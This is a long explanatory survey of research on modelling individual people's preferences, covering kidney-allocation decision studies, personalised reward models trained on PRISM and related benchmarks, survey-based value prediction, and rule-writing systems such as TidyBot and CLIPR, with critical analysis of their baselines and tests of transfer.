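The simulated deciders' shortcuts come from an interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 20 Americans, members of the public rather than doctors. They said which facts about a patient should matter, then thought aloud while choosing between the two patients in each of three pairs.

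Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. Three considered only whether there were any dependents, not how many, and one of these explained that a child losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others ignored differences they considered too small, such as a two-year difference in time on the waiting list.

The importance of a feature could also depend on the rest of the case. Two people thought dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. A third gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in another because the patients in the first pair were more alike in every other way.

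In difficult cases, eight of the 20 people based their decision on a single feature. One of them felt that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out here" and chose whoever had waited longest. Four people gave the patients points instead. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether something mattered, and six were unsure of some of their judgements.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that weighted sums leave out much of this reasoning. The new two-stage model captures more of it, but not all:

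| What interviewees described | Weighted sum | New two-stage model, as fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Treating dependents as present or absent | No | Yes |
| Letting one fact about a patient change the importance of another | No | Yes, for one chosen fact |
| Checking features in order of importance | Yes, if the weights fall steeply enough | Yes |
| Ignoring small differences between patients | No | Not in general |
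| Changing a feature's weight when the patients are close on everything else | No | No |
| Changing their minds | No | No |

The model can't ignore small differences in general because it processes each patient separately before comparing them. Suppose someone ignores two-year gaps in time on the waiting list but not four-year gaps. If the model gives equal scores to patients who have waited 1 and 3 years, and to patients who have waited 3 and 5 years, it must also give equal scores to those who have waited 1 and 5 years, although they are four years apart.

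The interviews also give some evidence for weighted sums. Keswani and colleagues showed people five descriptions of how they might decide, including trusting their gut and following if-then rules. Most said the best match was giving each feature a weight and adding or comparing the weights, although they could say only which weights were larger and could not give numbers.

People's descriptions of their reasoning may not match what drives their choices. Hoffman's psychologist described an elaborate method, but a plain weighted sum predicted the ratings better. Thinking aloud about real pairs is probably more reliable than describing a method from memory, but three pairs per person are far too few to fit a model and check what people say against it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) collected both choices and descriptions from the same people, asking participants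 who finished five sessions of kidney questions to rank the features and describe their strategy. If someone's description agreed with a threshold learned from their choices, that would be better evidence than either alone.

### Why weighted sums predict so well

Hoffman used the term *paramorphic representation* for a formula that matches a person's judgements without describing how they make them. "Paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

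In *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued that weighted sums do well when each feature tends to push the answer in one direction, and that the exact weights often make little difference. The kidney questions mostly fit this description, since more years of life rarely count against a patient.

A model can predict most of a person's choices with the wrong weights. Suppose someone gives three features weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a model weights them equally. If the features are independent and follow a bell curve, the model and the person make the same choice in about 88% of random pairs. That is close to the best accuracies in the kidney studies, even though the model misses that the person cares three times as much about the first feature as the third. An accuracy of around 90% therefore doesn't show that a model has the right relative weights, let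 alone the right process.

A model can also match every choice a person makes without showing how the person made it. For example, someone choosing between patients might first check whether each has dependents, then compare decades of life gained, and use waiting time only to break a remaining tie. Suppose patients can gain 1, 2 or 3 decades and have waited between 0 and 9 years. A model that gives 100 points for having dependents, 10 per decade and 1 per year of waiting will make exactly the same choices, even though the person never adds anything up.

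The two formulas in Hoffman's X + Y example agreed on every possible input, but here the points model and the person can disagree. If one patient had waited 15 years longer than another but would gain one decade less, the points model would favour the patient who had waited longer, while the person would favour the one who would gain more. So some differences in process show up in choices, but only when a test goes beyond the range of the training data.

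Cousins and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for recommender systems, where a service may only need to guess what someone will pick. They think kidney allocation is different because there is no correct answer to check the model against, so people have to inspect its reasoning. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to high-stakes decisions in general, and cites a survey in which many users called similar reasoning "essential" when an AI's rationale mattered to them. The survey is evidence about what users want, but it doesn't show that a model with human-like reasoning makes better decisions.

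As in the flat hunt, how much the missing threshold matters depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that only wanted to predict P4's answers to another 60 random pairs from Study One could use logistic regression and lose little accuracy. If it wanted to turn P4's views into a policy for real patients, some of whom have five children, the threshold that logistic regression misses could change who gets a kidney.

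### Whether any of this tested transfer

None of these kidney studies seems to have tested whether the rule learned for a person transfers to new features or new kinds of decision. Cousins and colleagues split each person's answers at random, which gives an ordinary held-out test. Study One has four features with three values each, so only 81 patients are possible, and each appears six or seven times in a typical training set. Almost every patient in the test pairs had therefore already appeared in training, though paired with a different patient.

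The original data contained six hand-picked pairs per study, half of them chosen to divide opinion. Cousins and colleagues removed these so that the remaining pairs would be random. This makes the accuracies easier to interpret, but it also leaves out the pairs most like a deliberate challenge to the models.

The larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues compared models fitted to different sessions and found that predictions got worse over time. The comparison used the same eight features throughout and tested whether a rule lasts.

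Boerstler and colleagues asked about child dependents in Study One and elderly dependents in Study Two. They excluded anyone who had taken part in their earlier kidney studies, so the two sets of answers come from different people. Researchers therefore cannot use the answers to test transfer by checking whether a person who favours parents also favours those who look after elderly relatives.

The new model would also need an extension to handle larger families. It learns a separate score for each value it has seen, so after Study One it has scores for 0, 1 and 2 dependents but none for 3. Its one-direction requirement only means that, if having more dependents helps a patient, a third can't count against the patient.

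The interviews could help in designing better tests, because people gave different reasons for caring about the same feature. Some valued time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. In the kidney questions, all three reasons favour the patient who has waited longer. A tester could separate the last two reasons by describing one patient who joined the list eight years ago but started dialysis only last year, and another who joined four years ago and has been on dialysis ever since. Someone who cares about the queue should favour the first patient, and someone who cares about suffering should favour the second. A model trained only on waiting time would predict that both people favour the first patient.

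## Reward models trained on real people's feedback

The kidney researchers could give their fictional patients children or drinking habits at random. In an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, nobody varies an answer's length, tone, accuracy and authorship independently, so a reward model trained on people's verdicts can learn to score answers by any of them.

Much of the research on this problem uses PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. About 1,400 people in 38 countries talked to language models about subjects they chose, though some conversations were meant to be about values or controversial topics. After their opening message, participants saw up to four answers from a pool of 21 models and rated each from 1 to 100. The model with the highest-rated answer continued the conversation and gave two answers per turn. Participants also described their background and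 wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model.

PRISM contains roughly 58,000 preference pairs, but only about 40 per person. Because people asked their own questions, two participants rarely judged the same answers.

### What a small reward model memorised

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for shortcuts that reward models learn from such data. They used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in India and the United States chose the best of four answers from one language model.

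Their measure compares how well a reward model predicts a choice with and without having trained on it:

memorisation = (average probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

Suppose someone prefers a one-line answer to a long one. If models trained on this pair give the choice an average probability of 90%, and models trained without it give 30%, the memorisation score is 0.6. The models can reproduce this choice after training on it, but the rest of the data did not lead them to predict it. For a pair in which the longer answer won, the two probabilities might be 95% and 85%, which gives a score of only 0.1.

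Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset, using each pair to train 20 models and holding it out from the other five. They held out whole users, because otherwise a model could learn someone's tastes from their other pairs. They then described each answer with 84 features, such as its length and politeness, and added what the datasets recorded about users and answers. A small neural network estimated how strongly each feature was associated with good or bad predictions. Together, the features explained between a third and two-thirds of the variation.

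In PRISM, the strongest of these features was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never received this information directly, but the 21 language models have recognisable styles. When an answer from a usually popular model lost, the reward models' predictions were much worse on unseen pairs but only moderately worse on pairs from training. They had learned a ranking of the language models and memorised the exceptions. Their ranking was also more consistent than people's. Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 language models by the scores of their winning answers and again by the scores of their losing answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 when people gave the scores and 0.80 when the reward models did.

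A popular model is presumably popular for a reason, so ranking models by popularity helps predict which answer people will prefer. The ranking is a shortcut, like rent in the flat hunt. It works as long as the same models keep writing the answers, but it can't help when one model wrote both answers in a pair. The reward models did worse on such pairs, including those they had trained on.

The reward models also predicted that people would prefer longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. They fit the cases in which someone preferred a short answer or a refusal only by memorising them. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred answer was a single word.

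In the Community Alignment dataset, the reward models made much worse predictions for held-out users who had at most finished secondary school. These users didn't differ noticeably from the others in their English or their choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised something specific to how these users were recruited.

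That conclusion is harder to accept than the one about authorship. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, and less-educated people from the first wave made up only about 2% of users, so their effects are hard to separate in these data. If the models had learned a shortcut that worked for this group, it should also have helped with the group's held-out members, since most of the group was always in training. The result fits better with a group whose choices were hard to predict from anyone else's.

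Verhoeven and colleagues also found that training helped most with easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one answer. They call this a misallocation, because a good model would learn a general rule for easy cases and save its memory for the difficult ones. But for PRISM, the training objective used the gap between a user's two ratings, which may partly explain the pattern. The objective for Community Alignment had no such term, and the pattern there was similar, though preference strength was estimated more roughly.

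The reward models had only a billion parameters. A check on PRISM with three billion parameters and fewer training runs gave very similar results, but Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to models above ten billion. They also trained for three passes through the data to make memorisation visible, although one pass gave the best predictions (65% accuracy on PRISM, against 63% after three). A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation. The features are only associated with good or bad predictions, and the study didn't test whether lengthening an answer raised its score.

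### Known users and newcomers

Reward models predicted people's choices in one group of PRISM pairs only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on those pairs. Many of the pairs involved politically charged topics, on which people with different views would prefer different answers. A model that gives everyone the same scores must get some people's preferences wrong on such pairs, which is an argument for personalised reward models.

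Researchers test these models in two ways. The first uses new prompts from people whose earlier choices were in the training data. The second uses people who were absent from training. The model adapts to a few of a newcomer's choices, then predicts the rest. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 1,287 PRISM users. They trained on half of the users and treated the other half as newcomers, and they split each person's data into one half for learning and one for testing. They repeated this with 20 different divisions of the users.

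Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, shows how a model can adapt to someone from very little data. It gives each answer two base scores, which are the same for everyone, and combines them with weights that depend on the user:

score for this user = w₁ × (first base score) + w₂ × (second base score)

The base scores have no names, but suppose the first tracks thoroughness and the second brevity. A long answer gets 0.9 and 0.2, and a short one gets 0.3 and 0.9. A newcomer starts with standard weights, say 0.6 and 0.4, which put the long answer ahead by 0.62 to 0.54. The newcomer's first few choices favour short answers, so the method adjusts the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, and the short answer now leads by 0.60 to 0.55. Training repeats this adjustment on known users to find starting weights from which one small step gives good predictions. It puts more emphasis on users whose choices the method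 predicts badly.

### A baseline that ignores who is asking

A personalised model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a model that gives everyone the same scores. In the flight studies, a model could do much better than chance without learning anything about the individual, because most real travellers like cheap flights.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark designed to make personal taste matter more. It draws on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers kept people with at least five preference pairs and used a language model to select questions whose best answer might depend on the person. They then kept only the pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed.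 This left 854 people, half reserved for testing.

The method uses a language model to generate possible reasons why someone preferred each answer. It keeps the reasons that help predict the same person's other choices, turns them into a written persona, and adds a few informative past choices. An automated judge was more accurate with this material than without it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 54% to 62%. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, fine-tuned on the same sources without information about who was asking, scored 68%.

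The table compares the methods on PRISM in both studies.

| Method | How it represents a person | Ryan and colleagues, 8B model | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Not at all | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| GPO | Reads their earlier choices alongside the new pair | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| VPL | Compresses their earlier choices into a list of numbers | 58.2% | 64.3% |
| PAL | As a blend of a few typical users | 54.2% | 61.5% |
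| LoRe | As weights on shared base scores | – | 63.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | As a written persona, with or without examples | 62.7–63.1% | 64.4% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | As weights on shared base scores, from a trained starting point | – | 64.9–65.3% |

In the first column of results, the older personalised methods score far below the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the user. The comparison was unequal, because the Bradley–Terry model was trained on the full datasets and the older personalised methods on filtered ones. When Cai and colleagues gave most methods the same numerical summaries of the answers, taken from an existing reward model, most of the gap disappeared, but none of the older personalised methods beat the Bradley–Terry model.

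Meta Reward Modeling beat the baseline by half a point, scoring 64.9% with the older base model that most of its competitors used. It scored 65.3% with a newer one. If personalisation changed one prediction in ten, a half-point lead would mean that 52.5% of the changed predictions were right.

It isn't clear that even this half point comes from treating people differently. With a single base score and positive user weights, a model would rank answers identically for everyone, because the weights only stretch or shrink the scores. Yet Cai and colleagues report only a slight improvement from using two base scores instead of one, and a negligible improvement from adding more. Some of the lead may come from better training of the shared scores.

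Every method was almost as accurate for new users as for known users. Meta Reward Modeling scored 65.3% for known users and 65.2% for new ones. Given the baseline's accuracy, the small gap more likely means that the method learned little about the known users than that it adapts very well to new ones.

More data per person seems to help. Cai and colleagues also used a dataset in which 40 people had each compared thousands of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 pairs from each known user and 50 from each new user, the baseline scored 68.1%, two of the earlier personalised methods scored 68.6%, and Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.3% with the older base model. The gains are still small, but on this dataset more than one personalised method beat the baseline.

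Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy was about 38%, below chance, for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users. Some of these users probably have unusual tastes, but luck could also explain part of the low accuracy. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, with 20 test pairs each, its accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth would still be about 46%.

*P-GenRM* reports a larger improvement, averaging 2.31% over earlier results on personalised benchmarks. The model gains about 3% more when it writes several scoring schemes for the user, applies them all and averages the results with scores based on similar users' preferences. Averaging several noisy judgements usually helps whether or not they are personal, so the fair baseline for this further gain is a non-personalised judge with the same number of attempts.

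### A benchmark with the user left out

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) constructed their test pairs instead of collecting them. They began with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different person. Each question came with a short list of what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these criteria and another written to avoid them.

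No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that current reward models struggle with personalisation. But in the main comparison, most of the models received no information about the user, so they couldn't have inferred anyone's personal criteria. The 76% is therefore a high score for a non-personalised baseline.

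Ma and colleagues explain the high score by an overlap between what these people wanted and what nearly everyone wants. In one example, somebody with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which most readers would consider good advice anyway. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human raters gave the preferred answers about society an average of 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. (For the personal criteria, the averages were 4.93 and 1.49.)

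Style also helped predict which answers were preferred. A simple classifier that saw only how often an answer used common function words, and was trained on other pairs from the benchmark, told preferred from rejected answers 61% to 65% of the time. Several of the reward models scored little better. Ma and colleagues have a good reply to the concern that the models relied on style. Rewriting every answer in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two points.

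When Gemini received the person's actual criteria, it scored 98% to 99%. So the answers differ in the intended way, but the models don't know the criteria. Giving reward models a raw record of the person's past questions made them less accurate on average. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to guess the criteria from this record. Giving the reward models these guesses recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above what they achieved without any history.

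They also fine-tuned personalised reward models. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, a Bradley–Terry model without the added user profile scored between 69% and 71%, beating every personalised method in all three subjects. With an 8-billion-parameter base, some personalised methods easily beat the Bradley–Terry model, but mainly because its score had dropped to around 60%. None of them reached the scores of the 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model.

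The people who asked the questions never chose between these answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can apply a list of wishes. The answer that best fits the list may differ from the one the same person would have picked.

### This person or people in general

A non-personalised baseline shows how far general taste can go. Two other designs try to remove general taste from the score.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, did this for product ratings with a benchmark called PerRecBench. A rating combines the quality of the item, the person's rating habits and how well the item suits that person. To isolate the last of these, PerRecBench groups people who rated the same item, which makes quality the same for all of them, and compares each rating with that person's usual one. Suppose three people have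 rated the same kettle:

| Person | Usual rating | Rating for the kettle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.7 | 4 | −0.7 |
| Ben | 2.9 | 4 | +1.1 |
| Chloe | 3.8 | 3 | −0.8 |

The model has to identify Ben as the person who liked the kettle most. The kettle's quality doesn't help, because it is the same for all three people. Ana's generosity as a rater would wrongly put her first. Yet a model could predict the raw ratings quite well from these two facts alone.

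Tan and colleagues tested 19 language models. Methods that predicted ratings well often failed to identify who liked an item more than usual, and performance on the two tasks was only weakly related. Larger models generally did better but still performed poorly. The subtraction is a rough correction, since some people give only 1s and 5s and others use only the middle of the scale, but it removes the most obvious ways a method can seem to capture personal preferences without doing so.

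Preference pairs cancel out a rater's generosity, which applies to both answers, but they don't control for quality, because one answer can simply be better. Controlling for quality would require different people to judge the same pair. If two people disagreed about a pair, a model that ignored the user would be right about one and wrong about the other, scoring exactly 50%. Any higher score would have to come from information about the users. PRISM is badly suited to this test because its participants asked their own questions. Community Alignment gave some users identical opening prompts, so a small version of the test might be possible there.

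In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the second design, which compares a model trained on someone's own ratings with models trained on other people's. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. Three language models also rated them. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings for 320 of the requests, then tested how well it ordered the ideas for the other 80.

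| Ratings to predict | Trained on own ratings | Trained on the other PhD researcher's | GPT-5.6 Terra's | Gemini 3.7 Flash's | Claude Haiku 4.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% |

For each researcher, the model trained on their own ratings did best. The last three columns exaggerate the difference between people and language models, because the models trained on machine ratings also received a literature review and the others didn't. The comparison between the two researchers doesn't have this problem. Training on a researcher's own ratings instead of the other's added 1.9 points for the first researcher and 5.3 for the second.

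Most of what these models learned wasn't specific to one person. The first researcher's model scored 26.6 points above chance, and a model trained without that researcher's ratings scored 24.7 points above chance. Without this comparison, readers could easily have taken 77% accuracy on unseen requests as evidence that the model had learned one person's research taste.

The test set contained at most 800 pairs per researcher, so the 1.9-point lead amounts to no more than about 15 pairs. The five-point lead is more convincing. Gu and colleagues call the 80 test requests validation requests. If they also used them to decide when to stop training, that would have slightly favoured each person's own model. Two researchers are also too few to show how much people differ in general.

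The shared part may not be good judgement about research either. Five language models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the five ideas for each request. Gu and colleagues didn't tell the raters which model wrote each idea, but as PRISM showed, a reward model may recognise writers by their style. If both researchers tended to prefer the strongest model's ideas, a reward model could score well by recognising that model's style. The test wouldn't reveal this, because the same five models wrote the ideas for the unseen requests.

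How far a person's own model outperforms the general model is evidence that it learned something personal, but doesn't show what it learned. For example, it might have learned only that a researcher likes shorter proposals.

Ryan and colleagues made a similar check on their written personas. PRISM participants had said what they wanted from a language model, so a language model could judge whether a persona matched its owner's statement. For the largest model they used, 56% of personas were a strong match, but 46% to 47% still matched when paired with random other participants. Most personas seem to have described many other people about as well as they described their owners.

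### Predicting what people say about their values

Surveys offer another kind of real data, in which the items are statements about values. An answer to a survey question has no length or writing style, so the shortcuts from PRISM don't apply. Everyone also answers the same questions, which makes it easy to compare predictions for one person with predictions for people in general.

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues tested transfer to unseen questions in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024). Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, turns World Values Survey answers into statements. A language model reads some of a person's statements and predicts which statements they would choose on other questions. The leading models at that point were right 55% to 65% of the time. Demographic details alone were not an adequate substitute for the person's own statements.

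Those figures are now out of date, and they are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 70% of people agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement scores 70% on it without using anyone's answers. The same accuracy is therefore more impressive on a question that splits people evenly than on one with broad agreement.

Models trained on surveys can also take a shortcut, because answers are correlated across a population. People who call religion very important are more likely to disapprove of divorce, so a model can predict disapproval from religiosity and usually be right. But it will be wrong about a devout person who supports divorce because of what happened to a sister. Testing for this would require scoring the model separately on people whose answers go against the usual pattern.

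### Unseen conversations from familiar sources

The PRISM results all come from conversations that the reward models hadn't seen, and the newcomer tests add people they hadn't seen. But the conversations come from the same project, and answers by the same 21 language models appear in both the training and test data. These are still ordinary held-out tests, and a reward model that has learned a good ranking of the 21 language models will pass them.

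Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out particular user groups or answering models. A tester could remove every answer by five of the 21 models from training and test only on pairs that include those answers. The existing PRISM data would be enough for this, and for reporting accuracy separately on pairs in which both answers came from one model or the shorter answer won. If a personalised model's small lead over the baseline grew on those pairs, that would be much better evidence than another half-point gain in accuracy on a random split.

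Rearranging the data cannot reveal the rule itself. Researchers could compare a model's estimates for the simulated travellers with the weights they had set, but they have no such weights for PRISM participants. A participant who gave a one-line answer 90 points and a long one 40 may like short answers, may have noticed a mistake in the long one, or may have disliked being lectured. The same person's other choices can make one explanation more likely, but with about 40 pairs, many of them from the same few conversations, several explanations will usually still fit. Distinguishing between them would take new questions, such as showing the person the long answer again with the mistake corrected. A later experiment did bring PRISM participants back, but it asked them to judge answers generated for them, and an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee that they will like those answers.

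## Preferences written down as rules and applied to new cases

Developers can't easily tell from a reward model's score, or from its internals, why it scores one answer above another. Some systems instead have a language model write a short list of plain-language rules describing what the person seems to want, then apply those rules to cases the person has never judged. The rules may still be wrong, but anyone can read them, including the person they describe, so mistakes should be easier to catch.

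### Where the black socks go

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, used this approach for a robot that tidies rooms. In their worked example, a person puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. A language model (a version of GPT-3) summarises this as "light-colored clothes" in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and uses the summary to place new clothes. When the same model places the new clothes without writing a summary first, it gives different answers. Those answers match another rule, which also fits all four examples:

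| New item | Light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet | Socks and yellow shirts in the drawer, other shirts in the closet |
|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
| White shirt | Drawer | Closet |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Closet |

The colour rule is shorter and most people would probably guess it, but the four examples don't identify it. Writing a summary adds the assumption that people sort their things by simple, nameable categories.

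That assumption suited the benchmark, which consists of 96 written scenarios in which a person sorts objects by attributes such as category, material or function. Each scenario gives two example objects for each drawer or shelf and tests the model on two more.

| Method | Accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, with no summary | 78.5% |
| Same place as the most similar example (best version) | 83.7% |
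| Summary by the language model | 91.2% |
| Summary by a human | 97.5% |

The same language model places the objects in the last two rows, so most of its remaining errors came from writing the rule rather than applying it. Its accuracy was almost the same on the example objects (91.8%) as on the unseen ones. An older version of GPT-3 dropped from 84.1% on the example objects to 75.7% on the unseen ones, because it tended to write "summaries" that only listed the example objects.

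Wu and colleagues also showed the scenarios to 40 people from their own institutions and asked which of two methods' placements better fitted the examples. When participants expressed a preference, they nearly always chose the method closer to the benchmark's answers. This shows that other people read the examples the way the benchmark's designers did. It doesn't show that the rules fit the owners' preferences, because participants weren't judging where their own belongings should go.

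The real robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly, but this figure is a poor measure of how well it applied preferences. The language model always chose the right place for the category that the vision system reported. The failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects.

### Asking before writing the rules

The obvious way to find out about the black socks is to ask. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, from May 2026, describes a system called CLIPR that does this. It works as follows:

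1. CLIPR starts with about ten sample requests and the possible responses to each, without being told which response the user would prefer. "Bring me a drink" might come with hot coffee, iced tea and cola.
2. A language model looks for ways in which the responses differ that the conversation hasn't settled yet, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks the user about one of them.
3. This repeats until the model judges that it knows enough or runs out of questions. It then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."
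4. CLIPR uses the rules to choose responses, and the user accepts each one or names a better one.
5. If accuracy in the latest batch falls unusually far below its past average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old rules on the decisions made since the last revision.

The last step is a limited safeguard because the decisions used for checking include the failures that prompted the revision, so a new rule that fixes only those failures will pass. In a test where a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR still accepted 8 of 33 proposed revisions, although average accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher with the check than without it.

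The main comparison uses three sets of household tasks. AmbiK contains requests to a kitchen robot, Housekeep covers where to put objects, and Mobile Manipulation covers which item to fetch. The figures are averages over four language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| GATE (asks questions and keeps the transcript instead of writing rules) | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
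| CIPHER (learns from the user's corrections; better version) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| TidyBot | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Examples with the correct answers, no rules | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

All these results are based on simulated answers. None of the datasets records one person's choices throughout, so the researchers wrote a profile for each dataset and worked out the correct responses from it. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user and was instructed never to invent a preference outside the profile. The researchers state that this tests whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profile resembles a real person.

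The simulated user also makes the task easier because it accurately reports its own rules when asked, which real people, like Hoffman's psychologist, may not do.

CLIPR clearly beat GATE on all three datasets, which suggests that condensing a conversation into rules helps a model use it. But CLIPR also received feedback during the test cases, and GATE and TidyBot didn't, so some of its lead may come from that feedback. Its lead over CIPHER on Housekeep is 3.4 points, which is small given that CLIPR's accuracy there varied by about 15 points across language models. Scores on Housekeep may be low because no short list of rules describes its "user", a composite that assigns each kind of object to the place annotators most often accepted.

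### Changing the kitchen and keeping the preference

To test transfer, the researchers wrote 55 more scenarios about seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food. Fourteen resemble the sample requests. The other 41 involve the same preferences in different situations. Some change the time of day or who is present, some introduce new foods or dietary needs, and some have nothing to do with kitchens.

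Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried three of the methods on these scenarios. The researchers then ran the same scenarios with a simulated user.

| Users | Scenarios | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | Familiar | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% | – |
| 30 people | Changed | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% | – |
| Simulated | Familiar | 94.6% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 55.4% |
| Simulated | Changed | 97.6% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 78.7% |

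Nearly every method did better on the changed scenarios, even though they were supposed to be harder. This may be because common sense was often enough to find the answer. A model that knew nothing about the simulated user got 78.7% of the changed scenarios right (last column). CLIPR's 87.3% is therefore much weaker evidence that a person's rules transferred than it first appears, and its two-point lead over GATE on these scenarios wasn't statistically significant.

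The familiar scenarios give stronger evidence, because the model with no information scored only 55.4% on them. On these scenarios, CLIPR beat GATE by 14.5 points with real people but lost with the simulated user. GATE's conversations with the simulated user could be up to three times as long, which may explain part of the reversal. Another plausible explanation is that written rules help most when people's answers are vague or incomplete.

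It is unclear how far the study tested people's own preferences. It used the same "fixed preference profile" for all three methods, and each scenario had a correct answer. If participants were answering on behalf of an assigned profile, the study was a useful test of communication with real people, but it did not test whether the rules predict what those people would choose for themselves.

All but one of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences. This would be stronger evidence if they had also rated somebody else's rules, because the written personas in Ryan and colleagues' study often fitted other people too.

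### Keeping only the rules that predict

CLIPR's rules come mostly from what people say. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer rules from people's choices and test them more strictly. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of research proposals. The system learned from 15 of the pairs and predicted the choices on the other 10.

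A language model first scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. The system then estimates how far a researcher prefers A to B:

preference for A = sum of (weight × A's lead on each criterion) + sum of (rule strength × (whether the rule applies to A − whether it applies to B))

A rule can express a preference that fixed weights can't, such as this invented example, "favours a new method only if the proposal also promises a proof". The weights start from a general model of which proposals are preferable, based on the judgments of three language models given information about how the research was later received. The researcher's own choices then adjust the weights and may add personal rules.

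To decide whether to keep a proposed rule, the system leaves out one of the 15 comparisons, refits the weights and the rule's strength on the other 14, and predicts the one it left out. It does this for all 15, with and without the rule. It keeps the rule only if the rule

- applies in at least five of the comparisons;
- corrects at least one wrong prediction;
- spoils no correct prediction;
- makes the researcher's actual choices more probable overall.

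This removes rules that describe only a single choice and rules that help in some cases but hurt in others. It also prevents a comparison from influencing the strength of a rule that is then used to predict that same comparison.

It can't rule out luck, though. The system proposes rules in response to its remaining errors on the same 15 comparisons, and the check refits a rule's strength but not its wording. Suppose 5 of the 15 predictions are wrong and a worthless rule reverses two predictions at random. The chance that both were wrong is 5/15 × 4/14, or about 10%. If the system tried ten independent rules like this, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one corrected two errors and spoiled nothing. (The other conditions would stop some of these.)

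The check also cannot detect a shortcut that holds in all 15 comparisons. If a researcher likes proposals from their own subfield, and those proposals all happen to promise proofs, a rule about proofs will predict every left-out choice. Leaving out one comparison at a time is still an ordinary held-out test. The 10 final pairs have a similar limitation because some of their proposals may have appeared in the 15 comparisons, even though the pairs themselves are new.

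| Model | Seven researchers | 50 simulated from publication records | 50 simulated with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 68.0% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| With personal weights | 67.9% | 57.3% | 60.6% |
| With personal weights and rules | 69.3% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

These scores give more weight to choices the researchers were confident about, and count a prediction only if the model picks the same proposal when the order is reversed. A language model shown the 15 comparisons and asked to predict the rest scored 47.9% on the seven researchers. The general model, which had seen none of their choices, scored 68.0%, and the full method scored 69.3%. Learning about the individuals therefore added 1.3 points, or roughly one of the 70 test pairs.

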